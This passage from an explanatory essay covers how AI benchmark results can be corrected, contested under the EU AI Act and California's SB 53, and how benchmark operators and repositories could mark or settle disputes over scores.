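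An evaluator can restate results by recalculating scores from the old outputs if it still has them and the error was in the scoring. If the questions were wrong, as some were in FrontierMath, the models have to answer the corrected versions. This may be impossible for models that their providers no longer offer, so the evaluator has to leave them out of the new table or mark their scores as results from the old version. The evaluator should also keep the old table available, with a date and version number, so that readers of earlier work can see which figures that work used.

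### What a provider can contest in law

These procedures bind only people who have agreed to them. The European Union's AI Act, however, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the provider's consent. The Commission's AI Office may do so if the documents it has requested aren't enough to establish whether the provider is complying with the Act. It may also investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

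The Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it and by when. It must also give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before it takes the measure, unless the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, normally within two months, and the court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

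These rights apply to measures and decisions, not to every score that the Commission's evaluators produce. If the AI Office finds that Model M helps with cyberattacks in 40% of tests but takes no action, the developer may have nothing to appeal, even if the figure harms its reputation. If the Commission restricts the model because of that result, the developer can argue that the tests were faulty, and will need the logs to do so.

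The Act leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including the choice of experts, to implementing acts. Those acts largely determine whether a provider can inspect the evaluators' logs or ask for a rerun before the Commission decides. The Commission has been able to evaluate models and fine their providers only since 2 August 2026, so the courts have had little time to consider what makes an AI evaluation too unreliable to support a decision.

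Other companies have weaker rights. A business that builds its own AI system on Model M can file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office if it believes the developer has broken the Act. It can't use this procedure just to have a benchmark score corrected.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no procedure for contesting an audit, even for a developer that receives unfavourable findings. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to commission an audit. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations. An outsider who thinks a developer misrepresented a safety evaluation can therefore complain to the attorney general, but can't compel an investigation or a correction.

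### Making disputes visible or settling them

Every Eval Ever does not choose between differing results, which makes sense when both are sound, as with LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores. Declaring only one of them correct would hide how much the harness affects scores. The project also copies many scores from other sources without their logs, so its maintainers often couldn't investigate a dispute.

But other disputes have a definite answer, such as whether an attack described in an EVMbench item works. An operator who left such an item marked "disputed" indefinitely would give a working demonstration and an unsupported denial the same weight. Readers would have to repeat the investigation themselves to learn the answer, which most would not do.

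Dispute notices are also easy to abuse, and readers will start to ignore them if a large share of the records in a database carry one. Asking challengers for specific evidence, as MLPerf does, would prevent much of this. A notice should also name the objector and the disputed step, and it should expire if the objector doesn't provide evidence by a set date.

An arbitrator needs access to the evidence, time to study it and no stake in the outcome, but few people in AI evaluation have all three. MLPerf's voters have the evidence and the expertise but compete with the companies they judge. An arbitrator's mistake may also do more harm than an open dispute, because readers stop investigating once they see a ruling. Publishing the reasons for a ruling, as SPEC does with "NC" results, lets others spot mistakes.

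Who settles a dispute should depend on the kind of question. A benchmark's operator should decide whether an item is faulty and whether a run followed the rules, because it wrote the items and the rules. It should decide by a deadline, publish its reasons and allow an appeal to someone who wasn't involved. Repositories should then attach the decision to the original record. They should keep disagreements about method or interpretation visible by showing both results side by side, because a committee's vote on whether a hundred coding tasks show that Model M can work unsupervised, for example, wouldn't be evidence about what the model can do.

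This arrangement doesn't work when the developer wrote the benchmark, ran it and keeps it private, as OpenAI did with the internal coding test it used for GPT-5.5. A dispute over such a score could be settled only by someone to whom the developer gives access, such as an embedded evaluator with permission to read the logs and publish a ruling. Until the developer grants that access, outsiders can at most add a visible notice that the score is disputed or unverified.
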